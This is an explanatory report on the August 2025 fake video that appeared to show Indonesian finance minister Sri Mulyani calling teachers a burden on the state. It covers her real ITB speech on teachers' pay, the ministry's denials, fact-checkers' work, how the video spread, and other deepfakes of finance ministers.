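# The deepfake video of Sri Mulyani calling teachers a "burden on the state" (Indonesia, August 2025)

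## What Sri Mulyani said about teachers' pay on 7 August 2025

In August 2025 a video spread on Indonesian social media in which the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, seemed to call teachers a burden on the state (*guru beban negara*). On 19 August her ministry dismissed it as a hoax and a deepfake, a recording in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Protests broke out in Jakarta six days later, looters ransacked her house at the end of the month, and President Prabowo Subianto replaced her on 8 September. The setting of the video was a real speech she gave on 7 August at the Bandung Institute of Technology (ITB). She did talk about the cost of teachers' pay in that speech, for about half a minute, and those remarks also drew criticism.

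Sri Mulyani was a managing director of the World Bank when President Joko Widodo called her back to the finance ministry in 2016. *Tindak Tutur dalam Pidato Sambutan Menteri Keuangan 'Sri Mulyani' (Konvensi Sains-Teknologi 2025)*, a linguistic study of the speech (Gusthini, Fitriyani and Istiningdias, 2026), explains that Indonesian law gives the president authority over state money and that the president delegates it to the finance minister. Because she held that authority, listeners could easily take her question about who should pay teachers as a statement of policy.

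### Teachers' pay and the education budget

What an Indonesian teacher earns depends largely on employment status. The national news agency ANTARA gave these monthly figures in September 2025:

| Status | Rupiah per month | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant (PNS), base salary | 1.68–6.37 million | 102–385 |
| Government contract (PPPK) | 1.93–7.32 million | 117–442 |
| "Honorer", primary school, average | 0.5–1.5 million | 30–91 |

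Teachers in the first two groups also receive family, food, certification and performance allowances. Honorer teachers belong to neither group, and their school or local government decides their pay. The lowest-paid honorer teachers earn less than a third of the lowest civil-service base salary.

In November 2024 Prabowo had announced higher pay for teachers, and his education minister spoke of an additional Rp2 million for certified teachers outside the civil service. According to *Finance minister Sri Mulyani's comments on teachers' and lecturers' salaries* (Rachman, 2025), the president's communication office then had to explain that teachers certified before 2024 would get only Rp500,000 more, bringing their allowance to Rp2 million a month. The government also planned cash assistance for non-civil-servant teachers without certification.

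University lecturers had a separate dispute with the ministry over a performance allowance known as *tukin*. ANTARA's *Sri Mulyani jelaskan alasan tak semua dosen menerima tukin* reports the minister's explanation of why some lecturers would not receive it. The state would top up a lecturer's professional allowance only if the *tukin* was higher. Lecturers at state universities with their own remuneration schemes would see no change.

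All this money comes out of the education budget, which the constitution requires to be at least a fifth of state spending. For 2025 that meant Rp724.3 trillion. On 15 August, eight days after the ITB speech, Prabowo presented the draft budget for 2026 to the House of Representatives (DPR). The Cabinet Secretariat's *Address of the President of the Republic of Indonesia* (2025) puts education at Rp757.8 trillion (about US$46.6 billion), the highest sum in the country's history. Of this, Rp178.7 trillion, a little under a quarter, was for the salaries, training and welfare of teachers and lecturers. Prabowo also announced Rp335 trillion for free meals for schoolchildren, expectant mothers and children under five, a programme that critics of the education budget repeatedly raised.

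### The passage in the speech

Sri Mulyani spoke at the Indonesian Science, Technology and Industry Convention, where Prabowo gave the keynote, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *President Prabowo Affirms Gov't Commitment to Promoting Science and Technology* (2025). Most of the audience were academics. The government portal Indonesia.go.id counted more than 2,200 participants in *LIVE* (2025), including 1,066 researchers, 401 rectors and vice-rectors and 351 lecturers. ITB posted a recording on its YouTube channel.

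Gusthini and her co-authors transcribed the speech from its fourth minute to just past its tenth and published twelve timestamped excerpts in Indonesian, with the minister's frequent switches into English. Sri Mulyani begins by describing the state budget as a tool for reaching national goals. At 06:07 she says that the constitution reserves 20 percent of the budget for education and that this year's share is Rp750 trillion, which is somewhat more than the official figure.

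Her sharper remarks come next and concern lecturers. At 07:00 she recalls demonstrations by teachers or lecturers who had not received their *tukin*, and adds that she is sure they were not the lecturers sitting in front of her. At 07:36 she says that intellect and achievement are not a matter of *sama rata sama rasa*, a phrase for treating everyone exactly alike. She says that becoming a lecturer should not bring an automatic "privilege" to an allowance, and that the state must also measure performance. Switching to English, she asks whether Indonesia should reward achievement or hand out money "for the sake of just equality". She then invites the universities to question themselves and recommend a better system of incentives. *The Government Reveals The Reason Why Teachers And Lecturers' Salaries Are Still*, a report by the news site VOI, focuses on these remarks about performance-based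 pay and omits the line about state finances.

From 08:36, Sri Mulyani divides education spending into three "clusters". The first is money that benefits pupils and students directly, such as scholarships and school operating costs. The second, which she reaches at 09:35, is money for teachers and lecturers, from salaries to the performance allowance. She says many people on social media are always complaining that nobody values a lecturer or a teacher because the pay isn't big. She calls this, too, "one of the challenges for state finances" (*salah satu tantangan bagi keuangan negara*). She then asks whether it must all be state money or whether there is participation from society (*apakah semuanya harus keuangan negara? Ataukah ada partisipasi dari masyarakat?*). By 10:07 she has moved on to the third cluster, buildings and equipment.

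She never explained what kind of participation she meant. *Masyarakat* can mean society, the community or the public, and the English reports use all three. Gusthini and her co-authors interpret her question as an indirect invitation to parents to contribute through school and university fees. That is a natural guess, but she may as easily have meant businesses or donors. The speech's theme was endowment funds, and VOI reported that she also spoke of tax deductions for companies that pay for research.

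### "Beban" and the English translations

The word *beban* (burden) does not appear in any of the twelve excerpts. They cover only part of what the minister said, so they do not prove that she never used the word that day. But the study prints the passage on teachers' pay in full, and there she uses the word *tantangan* (challenge) to refer to the problem of low pay, not to teachers themselves.

One report of the genuine speech does use the word "burden". Rachman wrote in the magazine Tempo on 17 August that the minister had asked whether the state should bear "the entire burden of the salary increase". The phrase is Rachman's paraphrase, and "burden" refers to the cost of a pay rise. Still, the wording is close to the sentence in the video, which probably helped the video sound like her.

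The English versions of the passage also differ on whose complaint it was. Estherina (2025), in *Sri Mulyani on low teachers' salaries*, quoted her as saying "I always say that being a teacher or lecturer is not appreciated". Rachman's version and Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) have the same "I". In these versions, the minister herself says that teachers are not appreciated. ANTARA (2025), in its report on the denial, used "I often see on social media comments such as", which attributes the complaint to the public. VOI's first report has no "I".

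The transcript supports ANTARA and VOI on what the sentence means. Its subject is *banyak*, "many", and there is no *saya*, "I". But Gusthini and her co-authors print the sentence in two slightly different forms, one in their abstract and one in their tables, so their text is not fully exact. Since so many newsrooms heard an "I", Sri Mulyani may well have said *saya*. That would change little, because she introduces the complaint with an "oh", as speakers do when they imitate someone else, and then treats it as a problem she has to answer.

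### Reports and criticism of the real remarks

Estherina's report appeared in Tempo on 9 August, ten days before the ministry's denial, so people could later compare the video with a published account of the speech. The headline included the question of whether the state should fund everything. The report quoted the passage from ITB's recording, described the three clusters and noted that the minister had not said what community participation would involve.

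It is harder to tell how much anger the speech caused before the video went viral. Neither Estherina nor Rachman quoted a critic. ANTARA wrote in September that the speech "immediately drew strong public reaction" and that critics accused the minister of disrespecting the profession, but the passage did not clearly separate the speech from the viral video. Gusthini and her co-authors say teachers and the wider public discussed the minister's words heavily on social media, but give no dates.

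After the denial, Ubaid Matraji, national coordinator of the Indonesian Education Monitoring Network (JPPI), made the fullest criticism of what she had actually said. In VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers*, he argued that the constitution obliges the state to fund education, including salaries, and that asking about community participation was "tantamount to giving up state responsibility". He blamed any strain on the budget on corruption and misdirected spending, especially on free meals, and said some teachers faced a wait of more than 50 years for certification and the allowance that comes with it. VOI noted that neither the minister nor her ministry had disowned the genuine quotation.

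Ubaid also accused her of not understanding the constitutional obligation. That accusation is weak, because she had cited the 20 percent mandate herself three and a half minutes before the passage he objected to, and a minimum share of the budget does not by itself rule out other sources of money. His complaint about priorities is stronger. The slide for her third cluster listed the free-meals programme, so pupils' meals were drawing on the same protected 20 percent of the budget as teachers' salaries. Jimly Asshiddiqie, a former chief justice of the Constitutional Court, made a related point in Batam News Asia's *Teacher Salaries Debate*, arguing that moving education money into other government programmes undermines the spirit of the rule.

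Other journalists also criticised her for what she actually said. ANTARA reported that the video was fake, but added that the original speech "was not actually positive in tone". After her removal, *Sri Mulyani's controversial statements before being replaced by Prabowo* (Fajri, 2025) covered the statements that had made her a target of public anger. It began with the ITB remarks, quoted them correctly and did not mention the video.

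Teachers' pay was a sensitive enough subject to cause trouble for other ministers too. On 3 September the religious affairs minister, Nasaruddin Umar, told trainee teachers that people who wanted to make money should become traders instead. He apologised the same day.

### Deepfakes, misleading edits and fact-checkers

The two main ways to turn a speech like this one into an insult are a deepfake and a misleading edit. *Manifestasi Post Truth* (Marbun, 2025) describes a deepfake as AI that manipulates a person's image and voice so realistically that viewers struggle to tell the result from a real recording. A misleading edit cuts, splices or captions real footage to change its meaning. It needs no AI, and *Analisis Semiotika Roland Barthes* (Maulia, 2026) uses the word "cheapfake" for such low-cost manipulation. The difference matters for the ITB speech because cutting alone cannot make a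 speaker say a word she never used, though a caption can attach any sentence to real footage.

When Sri Mulyani left office, footage of her in tears at a parliamentary meeting in 2024 circulated as her farewell. The newspaper Kompas found that the footage was real but misdescribed, according to the communications ministry's daily bulletin, Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital's *12 September 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2025). Two months later, a video appeared to show her successor, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, promising to expose the causes of losses at state-owned companies. Fact-checkers saw that his mouth did not match the sound and ran the clip through Hive Moderation, an AI-detection tool, which flagged it as AI-made, according to Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital's *16 November 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2025).

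The Purbaya check came from TurnBackHoax, the website of Mafindo (the Indonesian Anti-Slander Society), a fact-checking organisation that relies on volunteers. Mafindo co-founder Aribowo Sasmito said in Firstpost's *Deepfake scam in Indonesia* that his team was finding new deepfake scams every week. Kompas, Tempo, Liputan6 and other newsrooms run their own fact-checking desks under the name Cek Fakta ("fact check").

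## What the video was: the denial and the fact-checks

The newsrooms that reported the denial agreed that Sri Mulyani had not called teachers a burden on the state at ITB, as did the critics who kept attacking her afterwards. It is much less clear how someone made it look as though she had. Her ministry described the video both as a deepfake and as an excerpt from her own speech, and most of those who repeated this relied on the ministry for the claim that AI was used.

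### Picture, sound and words

Maulia, who studied one copy posted on X, gives the fullest description of the video's visuals. A woman who looks like Sri Mulyani stands on a stage in formal dress, with a conference room behind her, and holds a document as if reading an official statement. Her expression is serious, her tone is even, and her lips move in time with the sound. Maulia saw no obvious sign of editing.

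The user who posted this copy added a text that opens with "Sri Mulyani: Guru itu Beban Negara" ("Sri Mulyani: Teachers are a burden on the state"). The user then addresses the minister directly, writing that any of her old teachers who heard her would be sad and sorry to have had such a pupil, and that if she can't yet give teachers a decent living, she should at least not hurt their feelings.

Marbun gives a longer and harsher sentence, in which teachers are a burden on the state "because they do not produce added value for the economy" (*karena tidak menghasilkan nilai tambah bagi ekonomi*). She lists a transcript among her materials but prints only this sentence. Her still from the video comes from the YouTube channel of the newspaper Harian Surya, so she may have worked from a news outlet's copy rather than an original upload.

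*Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists a Kompas headline of 20 August with a third wording, in which the minister calls teachers' *pay* (*gaji guru*) the burden. This is a much milder claim, and close to Rachman's paraphrase of the real speech.

The journalists may have seen different files, or they may have described one file loosely. Maulia does not make clear whether she heard the sentence or read it, because her table lists it under "text narration or speech in the video". If the sentence appeared only in the text around the clip, an unedited excerpt of the ITB recording would look just as she describes it, with the lips matching the sound.

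Maulia also probably has the year of the post wrong. She repeatedly dates it to 18 November 2024, almost nine months before the ITB speech, but the ministry traced the video to that speech, and Marbun says it first circulated in August 2025. If Maulia meant November 2025, the copy she studied was a repost from after Sri Mulyani had left office.

### The denials of 19 August

Deni Surjantoro, who heads the finance ministry's communication bureau, responded to the video on Tuesday 19 August. "The Minister of Finance never made such a statement," he said, according to ANTARA. He said the video was a deepfake and an edited excerpt from the speech at ITB.

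Sri Mulyani had posted her own denial on Instagram by the same day. Tempo reported that she called the video "a hoax, a result of deepfake" and said somebody had spliced it together from several clips of her speech. She had turned off comments on her account. Tempo asked her why but had received no answer by publication.

In these accounts, neither she nor her spokesman said who had made the video, which parts of it were AI-generated, or how the ministry had determined that AI was used. She could tell from her memory of the speech that she had never said the sentence, but not whether a computer had generated the voice.

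Other outlets did not always repeat both parts of this description. Polri's *Finance Ministry Denies Minister Sri Mulyani Called Teachers a State Burden* (2025), on the national police's news portal, kept both, calling the footage "a manipulated deepfake and a misleading cut". VOI wrote only of a deepfake taken from the speech. CNN Indonesia's headline of 20 August described the video as "Hasil Deepfake" (the result of a deepfake) and did not mention an edit. Within a day or so, "deepfake" had become the usual name for the video.

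### Deepfake, edit or both

Both parts of the denial could be true of the same video. A forger could take a stretch of the ITB recording, generate a new sentence in the minister's voice and alter her lips to match, leaving most of the picture real.

Many Indonesian hoaxes worked in roughly this way. *Laporan Isu Hoaks*, the communications ministry's bulletin for 22 August 2025 (Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital, 2025), includes a video in which the governor of West Java, Dedi Mulyadi, stands at a podium and appears to read out the prizes offered by an online gambling site. Kompas traced the footage to the provincial government's YouTube channel. In the original, he congratulated and thanked everyone active in sport at the opening of a national sports festival. Kompas concluded that AI had produced the voice in the gambling video.

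Forgers had used Sri Mulyani's image similarly before. Tribratanews Jabar, the news site of the West Java police, carried a fact-check of TikTok videos in which she seemed to announce grants for small businesses. The checkers found the original on her Instagram account, in a July 2024 post from a G20 meeting. Liputan6's *Deretan Hoaks Catut Nama Sri Mulyani Beredar di Media Sosial, Cek Daftarnya* (2026), a round-up of hoaxes that use her name, also describes old footage of her edited with AI.

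But the minister's remark about several spliced clips also fits a video made without AI, in which case "deepfake" would be the wrong word. Somebody could have cut her half minute on teachers' pay down to the line about a challenge for state finances and put the insult in a caption. That would explain why her lips match the audio and why the wording varies between reports, since people who retell a caption are less likely to quote it exactly.

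A splice can also add audio from another recording. The bulletin of 22 August includes a video in which the head of the traffic police, Agus Suryonugroho, seems to abolish vehicle tax. Kompas found that the pictures showed him at a briefing in February and that the voice was a real recording of another police general, Firman Shantyabudi. A forger could have taken the word *beban* from another speech by Sri Mulyani in the same way, since a finance minister has many occasions to use it.

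Or there were two videos, one made with AI and one merely cut, and the ministry covered both in one sentence.

Marbun's study has the same ambiguity as the denial. She writes that AI imitated the minister's face, voice and manner of speaking with almost perfect synchronisation, and that somebody "brutally" cut the original speech. She does not separate the real frames and words from the synthetic ones. Still, the longer sentence she reports is the best sign that at least one version contained synthetic speech. She says she transcribed the sound, and none of the news accounts of the ITB speech include the remark about added value, so trimming alone is unlikely to have produced it. The remark could have come from a caption, however, which is hard to rule out without her transcript.

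The video was most likely real footage from ITB with an AI-generated sentence dubbed over it, but this is a guess based on second-hand descriptions. Anyone with the file could compare it with ITB's recording on YouTube. Any section where the frames matched but the sound did not would be the forged part, and they could run that section through a voice detector.

### Who tested the file

Indonesian fact-checkers ran tests like this in the same week. Another video in the 22 August bulletin appears to show police urging people to gamble online in a sporting spirit. TurnBackHoax ran the audio through Hiya Deepfake Voice Detector, which gave it 28 out of 100 and the comment "The sampled voice is likely a deepfake". Such tools make mistakes, but publishing the tool's name and score allows others to repeat the test.

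No forensic result of this sort for the Sri Mulyani video appears in the studies by Marbun and Maulia or in the news reports of the denial. The checks that they and the OECD entry mention come to this:

| Outlet | Date in 2025 | Version examined | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kompas (fact-check video) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Made with AI |
| Tempo | 19 August | None specified | Reported the denial and quoted ITB's recording | Hoax and deepfake, in the minister's words |
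| CNN Indonesia | 20 August | None specified | Headline reports the denial | Hoax and deepfake, in the minister's words |
| Mafindo, through Liputan6 and others | 27 August | None specified | Not given | Deepfake |

Marbun writes that Kompas, Tempo and CNN Indonesia all checked the video and found it was a deepfake, but she cites only the Kompas video for this. Its title begins with *klarifikasi* (clarification) and calls the minister's statement an AI fabrication. This is the closest thing to an independent verdict on the clip, and Kompas may well have tested the clip itself.

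The label gives some reason for doubt, however. In the bulletin of 22 August, Kompas labelled its checks on the governor and the traffic police chief *hoaks*. The one check it labelled *klarifikasi* concerned a foreign traveller who said he had lost US$5,000 during an inspection at Jakarta's airport. The evidence in that case was a customs official's denial and his account of the security camera footage. This example shows that a Kompas "clarification" could rest on the word of the institution being criticised, though a single case doesn't establish a general practice.

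Tempo printed the passage about teachers' pay from ITB's recording alongside the denial, so that readers could see what the minister had said. ANTARA printed the passage too, and Estherina had already quoted it on 9 August, before anyone at the ministry had a reason to edit it. These comparisons are good evidence against the claim that Sri Mulyani insulted teachers in that passage, but they do not show whether the voice in the video was synthetic.

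On 27 August, Liputan6, ANTARA and Republika reported Mafindo's warning that fake content easily sets people against one another. All three headlines used the video as the example, and ANTARA's and Republika's called it a deepfake. The OECD's summaries of the ANTARA and Republika stories mention AI detection tools in general terms, but don't report that Mafindo ran one on this video or give a score.

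Neither academic study ran a detector on the video. Maulia analysed its symbolism and relied on "a number of media" for the finding that it was AI-made. Marbun checked her material against the video itself, the official clarification, and the facts about teachers' welfare and the budget.

The OECD entry is not independent confirmation, though it looks more authoritative than any of these. AI wrote its summary and reasoning from press articles. Both carry the tag "[AI generated]" and appear below a notice that the content should not be treated as the OECD's official view. All 19 articles it lists date from 20 to 27 August, after the ministry had called the video a deepfake, and three of them are ANTARA's versions of the same Mafindo story. The entry gives part of the reason for its classification as "financial fraud", which nobody has alleged in this case. That explanation is almost word for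 word the same as the entry's note on a CNN Indonesia article about deepfakes impersonating various officials.

The police portal's article is also second-hand, since it quotes Deni from ANTARA's website. A search turns up many pages that call the video a deepfake, but most of them are based on what the ministry and the minister said on 19 August. Kompas and Mafindo are the possible exceptions.

### The question she did not take back

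Most of Sri Mulyani's critics did not defend the video. VOI's commentary accepts that the sentence was "the result of fabrication", but argues that the government still regards teachers as a burden. Its main evidence is her real question about who should pay, which neither she nor the ministry had disowned. Dompet Dhuafa's *Teachers’ and Lecturers’ Salaries*, a commentary by an Indonesian charity, starts from her real remarks and reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the remarks honest and a reminder that teachers "have long been viewed as a burden on the state".

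This argument has some merit. Asking whether others should share a cost suggests that the cost is heavy, so "burden" is a hostile but recognisable paraphrase. Ubaid Matraji, whom VOI quoted, complained about how the government spends education money, and that complaint does not depend on the video.

It is weaker as an account of the minister's attitude to teachers. She had described low pay as a challenge for the budget, which is very different from calling teachers worthless. Tempo reported that in the same presentation she listed professional allowances for 477,700 teachers outside the civil service and certification for 666,900. Ubaid could fairly answer that this was not enough. But the critics stated their conclusion about the government in their own words, while whoever made the video presented that conclusion as a quotation from her.

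### The liar's dividend

When a politician calls a video a deepfake without publishing a test, people may suspect that she is using the technology as an excuse. Once the public knows that deepfakes can make false events look real, a person embarrassed by a genuine recording can deny it more believably. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend, a term that *Ancaman Deepfake* (Priadi, Hanura and Pratomo, 2026) traces to a 2019 article by the American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Priadi and colleagues consider such denials a greater danger than deepfakes that deceive people, and expect Indonesia to be vulnerable because many people there have little training in judging what they see online.

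Sri Mulyani's denial only partly fits the liar's dividend, which benefits people who disown something real. The evidence indicates that she never called teachers a burden on the state. Kompas and Mafindo judged the video fake, and VOI, which had every reason to expose a false denial, accepted that somebody had fabricated the words. She also didn't use the word "deepfake" to disown her question about who should pay teachers. ITB's recording of the question was on YouTube, and Tempo quoted from it on the day of her denial.

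If some of the clips in circulation were plain cuts from the real speech, calling "the video" a deepfake gave people a reason to dismiss those as well. A reader who saw only the word "hoax" could also conclude that the whole quarrel over teachers' pay was based on a forgery. ANTARA avoided this in its September commentary by reporting the hoax, then quoting Sri Mulyani's question and pointing out that she had never explained it.

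Sri Mulyani's denial on Instagram was credible because the university had filmed the speech and a reporter had quoted from the recording ten days earlier. The wording of the denial could not have settled the matter, because she could have posted the same message even if she had said the sentence.

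## How the video spread and how far the corrections reached

The video went viral in mid-August 2025, sometime in the twelve days between the speech and the denials. Its maker and first upload remain unknown, and the published audience figures are rough.

### From the speech to the denials

Ika Idris, who co-directs a social media research group at Monash University, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* that people were sharing the video around two weeks before the protests peaked. Her team found that anger online was highest on 28–30 August, which would put the sharing at about 14–16 August. Other accounts are consistent with this. Sri Mulyani described the video as "widely circulated" in the denial that Tempo quoted on 19 August. A commentator who witnessed the events recalls in Modern Diplomacy's *Deepfakes and the Fragility of Democracy*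 (2025) that the video circulated for several days before they escalated.

If the estimate is right, people were already arguing about the pay of teachers and lecturers when the video appeared. On 9 August Estherina wrote that the issue had recently been getting more attention on social media.

The two academic studies do not date the first upload either. Marbun gives only the month, and Maulia dates her copy on X to November 2024, which is impossible because the speech had not yet happened. Maulia names the account and X displays a date on every post, so anyone who finds the post could correct the date.

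Marbun reports that the video circulated on TikTok, X, YouTube and WhatsApp. Maulia names three of the four in a sentence almost identical to Marbun's, so hers is probably not a separate observation. Teresia (2025), in *Indonesia urges TikTok, Meta to act against harmful online content*, reported that the deputy communications minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, saw disinformation spreading on TikTok and Instagram in particular and that he gave the video as an example. He was speaking of disinformation in general, so this is weak evidence of where this video spread most.

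Maulia's X post is the only upload by an ordinary user that either study describes. WhatsApp chats are private, so outsiders could not count the copies shared there.

### Who passed it on

According to Idris, educated people also shared the video, including university professors and professionals, but she gives no numbers or examples. Lecturers had a reason to believe it, since the minister's sharpest real remarks on 7 August were about their allowances.

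This complicates a common explanation, which A’yun, Putri and Putri (2025) give in *Deepfake dan Disinformasi*. They write that the public quickly believed the video without checking it, and they see this as a sign of Indonesia's poor media literacy, but they have no data on who believed it. Professors may be no better than anyone else at hearing a dubbed voice, but many of them knew the pay dispute well, which could have made the "burden on the state" remark more plausible to them.

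The user behind Maulia's X post reproached the minister as if she had really said the words, which is how someone fooled by the video would write. Nothing in the post suggests that this user made the video. The post opened with the supposed quotation, so people scrolling past could read the insult without playing the clip.

Sri Mulyani blamed "irresponsible individuals" in her denial but named no one, according to ANTARA. Marbun classifies the video as disinformation, which she defines as falsehood spread deliberately to mislead or harm. That describes what the maker did, if the maker dubbed in a new sentence, but people who shared the video because they thought it was real were spreading what Marbun defines as misinformation, which is unintentional. She also says the aim was to provoke distrust of the government, but a maker who only wanted clicks could have produced the same video.

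### Two studies of the video's reception

Marbun uses linguist Norman Fairclough's critical discourse analysis, which examines a text, then how people produce, distribute and consume it, then the social conflict around it. For the second step, she searched social media to map the video's spread. She reports that the video drew "tens to hundreds of thousands" of views and shares, while the clarifications drew little engagement. She concludes that the official corrections were ineffective.

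Marbun's figures can't support such a firm conclusion. The range is very wide and combines shares, which are deliberate, with views that may last only a second. She does not list the posts she counted and gives no number for the corrections. She consulted her online sources in November, more than two months after the events. Sri Mulyani had also switched off comments on her Instagram account, which lowered the visible engagement with the best-known denial regardless of what readers thought of it.

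Marbun attributes the video's success to filter bubbles, in which algorithms show users more of what they already like, and to echo chambers, closed groups whose members repeat the same beliefs. She did not measure either, which would have required knowing what individual users saw and from whom. The title of one work she cites, *Echo chamber? What echo chamber?*, suggests doubt about echo chambers. If professors, professionals and angry X users were all sharing the video, it had probably spread well beyond one closed group.

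Maulia's narrower study examined a single X post, chosen because it showed Sri Mulyani, contained manipulated images and suited her topic. She used the method of the French critic Roland Barthes, who distinguished a sign's literal meaning from its associations and from the "myth" that people come to accept as natural. In her reading, the post literally shows a minister reading out a statement, its association is that teachers are a cost to the state, and its myth is that the government does not care about teachers.

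The post had tens of thousands of views, hundreds of comments, and hundreds of likes and shares. Maulia writes that many commenters believed the claim and used it to criticise the government, but she does not say how many comments she read or how she sorted them. Her method is suited to studying what the video meant to people, but one post chosen for its content cannot show how far the video spread. According to Teresia, TikTok and Instagram each have more than 100 million accounts in Indonesia, so tens of thousands of views is a modest audience unless there were many such posts.

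The wrong date matters because Maulia argues that the video kept spreading after the media had exposed it. Views on a post from November 2025 would support her argument, since they would have come three months after the denials. But if the post is from mid-August, most of its views may have come before any correction was published.

### Where the corrections appeared

The 19 articles in the OECD's incident database give a rough picture of the press coverage. Nine are from 20 August, the day after the denials, and five of those have headlines that include the question of what a deepfake is. Two are from the 21st, two from the 22nd, and the other six from the 27th, so the list has nothing from 25 August, the day of the first protest, or the days just before it. The list is incomplete, since it omits the reports of 19 August by Tempo and ANTARA.

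CNN Indonesia posted the minister's full speech on YouTube under a title that called the viral video a hoax. This was probably one of the more useful corrections, because viewers could hear her actual words instead of having to trust the ministry.

It is hard to say how many people saw the video or the corrections. The visitor counter on Polri's English-language article about the denial stood at 2,605, far below the views of Maulia's X post. But that counter is a poor measure of the corrections' reach, because Kompas and CNN Indonesia surely had much larger audiences than an English page on a police website. It is plausible that the video reached more people than the corrections, but nobody has shown that it did.

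Idris writes that the outrage persisted after the denials, and thinks a video that matches people's experience can feel truer than an official correction. Maulia cites an experiment by Li and Yang (2024) in which labelling content as AI-generated did not always make people trust it less or less willing to share it. But the lasting anger does not by itself show that the correction failed. Some people never saw it or refused to believe it, while others, like Ubaid Matraji of the education monitoring network, accepted it and stayed angry about what the minister had really said.

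Five of the six articles from 27 August reported Mafindo's warning that fake content easily sets people against one another. The headlines use the phrase *adu domba*, literally "making rams fight". The reasons given in the OECD's machine-written summaries are that the video had spread widely, misled the public and caused anger and division. The summaries mention detection tools and efforts by society as remedies, without details.

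*Adu domba* usually implies that an outsider started the quarrel, but teachers and lecturers had been arguing with the government about pay long before the forger's video gave them a new reason to be angry.

### Platforms and police

Also on 27 August, Angga announced that the government had summoned Meta and TikTok. He wanted them to remove harmful content, including pornography and online gambling, without waiting for an official request. The penalties he listed ranged from reprimands and fines to removal from the register of electronic platforms. The companies did not immediately respond to Teresia. VOI reported that the ministry also planned to invite X and YouTube. Neither outlet reported that a platform had removed a copy of the video or that the ministry had asked for its removal.

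Three days later TikTok suspended live streaming in Indonesia for several days, citing growing violence at demonstrations, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Minister Claims TikTok Voluntarily Shuts Down Live Feature During Mass Protest*. The suspension did not affect recorded clips. The dispute with Meta continued into March 2026, when the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, made an unannounced visit to its Jakarta office. Her ministry then warned the company about its low compliance with the rules on disinformation and gambling, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Indonesia gives Meta 'stern warning' over disinformation*.

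TikTok did remove fakes of Indonesian politicians in other cases. Earlier in 2025 it took down a deepfake of President Prabowo offering cash, along with the account that posted it, Firstpost reported. Another account with thousands of followers had posted 100 videos since January, most of them similar deepfakes.

Police had also dealt with similar forgeries. In January 2025 they arrested a man who had used cloned faces and voices of officials to swindle people, according to OECD's *Indonesian Police Arrest Fraudster Using AI Deepfake to Impersonate Officials* (2025). One headline in that entry includes Sri Mulyani among the officials he impersonated. Teresia, Idris, Marbun and Maulia mention no suspect or investigation for the teacher video, though police may have opened a case that the press did not cover. That case would have been harder because the video contained no request to viewers,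 whereas a swindler has to tell victims where to send money, which gives investigators something to follow.

### Other fakes of finance ministers

Most earlier fakes of Sri Mulyani offered money. *Doctored videos of Indonesian finance minister promote ‘free cash’ hoax*, an article by the news agency AFP in EMEA Tribune, describes a SnackVideo post of 24 August 2024 in which she appears to promise viewers Rp20 million for business capital or to pay off debts. She refers to "this TikTok video", so somebody had probably copied the clip from TikTok to SnackVideo. Tribratanews Jabar lists fact-checks from September and October 2024 of offers of Rp50 million, both labelled *penipuan* (fraud). One of the accounts involved was named "bantuan_bansos42", after the Indonesian words for aid and social assistance.

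The same offers continued under her successor, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa. In June 2026 the finance ministry denied that he had urged people to register for local government grants, as he appeared to do in a video. Nugraha (2026), in *Video of Minister Purbaya Urging Public to Register for Grant Assistance*, called it the latest in a series. A month later, the communications ministry's daily bulletin, Komdigi's *20 Juli 2026 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2026), included a video of Purbaya and Prabowo announcing grants. When Suahasil Nazara became finance minister, hoaxes targeted him too, on subjects from aid money to corruption, according to Liputan6's *Deretan Hoaks Sasar Menkeu Suahasil, dari Program Bantuan Dana hingga Korupsi* (2026).

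Several fakes did not promise money. Komdigi's *06 Agustus 2026 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2026) covers a video in which Purbaya demands death sentences for corrupt officials. The fact-checkers traced the footage to a Kompas TV clip of him answering reporters' questions about tax amnesty and illegal cigarettes, and an Indian group, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, found that AI had generated the content. This fake, like the one about losses at state companies, makes the minister look tough on wrongdoing. Liputan6's *Purbaya Masih Jadi Sasaran Hoaks, Bagikan Dana Hibah hingga Foto Berbaju Tahanan* (2026) lists a fake photo of Purbaya in prison clothes, which is closer to the teacher video because it makes him look bad.

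| Date of denial or check | Minister | Apparent message | Original footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sri Mulyani | Teachers are a burden on the state | ITB speech, 12 days old |
| July 2026 | Purbaya, with Prabowo | The government is giving out grants | Meeting at Prabowo's home, 9 months old |
| August 2026 | Purbaya | Corrupt officials should die | Answers to reporters, over 10 months old |

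The two later forgers used old footage unrelated to their message. Liputan6's *Kumpulan Hoaks Catut Nama Menkeu Purbaya dan Gunakan AI, Simak Daftarnya* (2026) similarly describes other Purbaya hoaxes as AI-edited footage of long-past events. The teacher video instead used a speech less than two weeks old in which the minister had discussed teachers' pay. A viewer who looked up the event would have found that she had spoken there on that subject. They would have had to listen to the recording to discover that it did not include the "burden on the state" remark.

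## Whether the video helped to inflame the unrest

The protests began six days after the ministry's denial, and looters broke into Sri Mulyani's house six days after that. The two crowds had different targets, so the video could have contributed to the looting even if it did nothing to start the protests.

### From the denial to the reshuffle

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Sri Mulyani speaks at ITB |
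| 13 August | She compares paying taxes to giving alms |
| 15 August | Some lawmakers dance at the annual parliamentary session |
| 19 August | She and her ministry deny the video |
| 25 August | Students protest at the DPR over lawmakers' allowances |
| 28 August | A police vehicle kills Affan Kurniawan |
| 30–31 August | Crowds loot the houses of four lawmakers and Sri Mulyani |
| 8 September | Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa replaces her |

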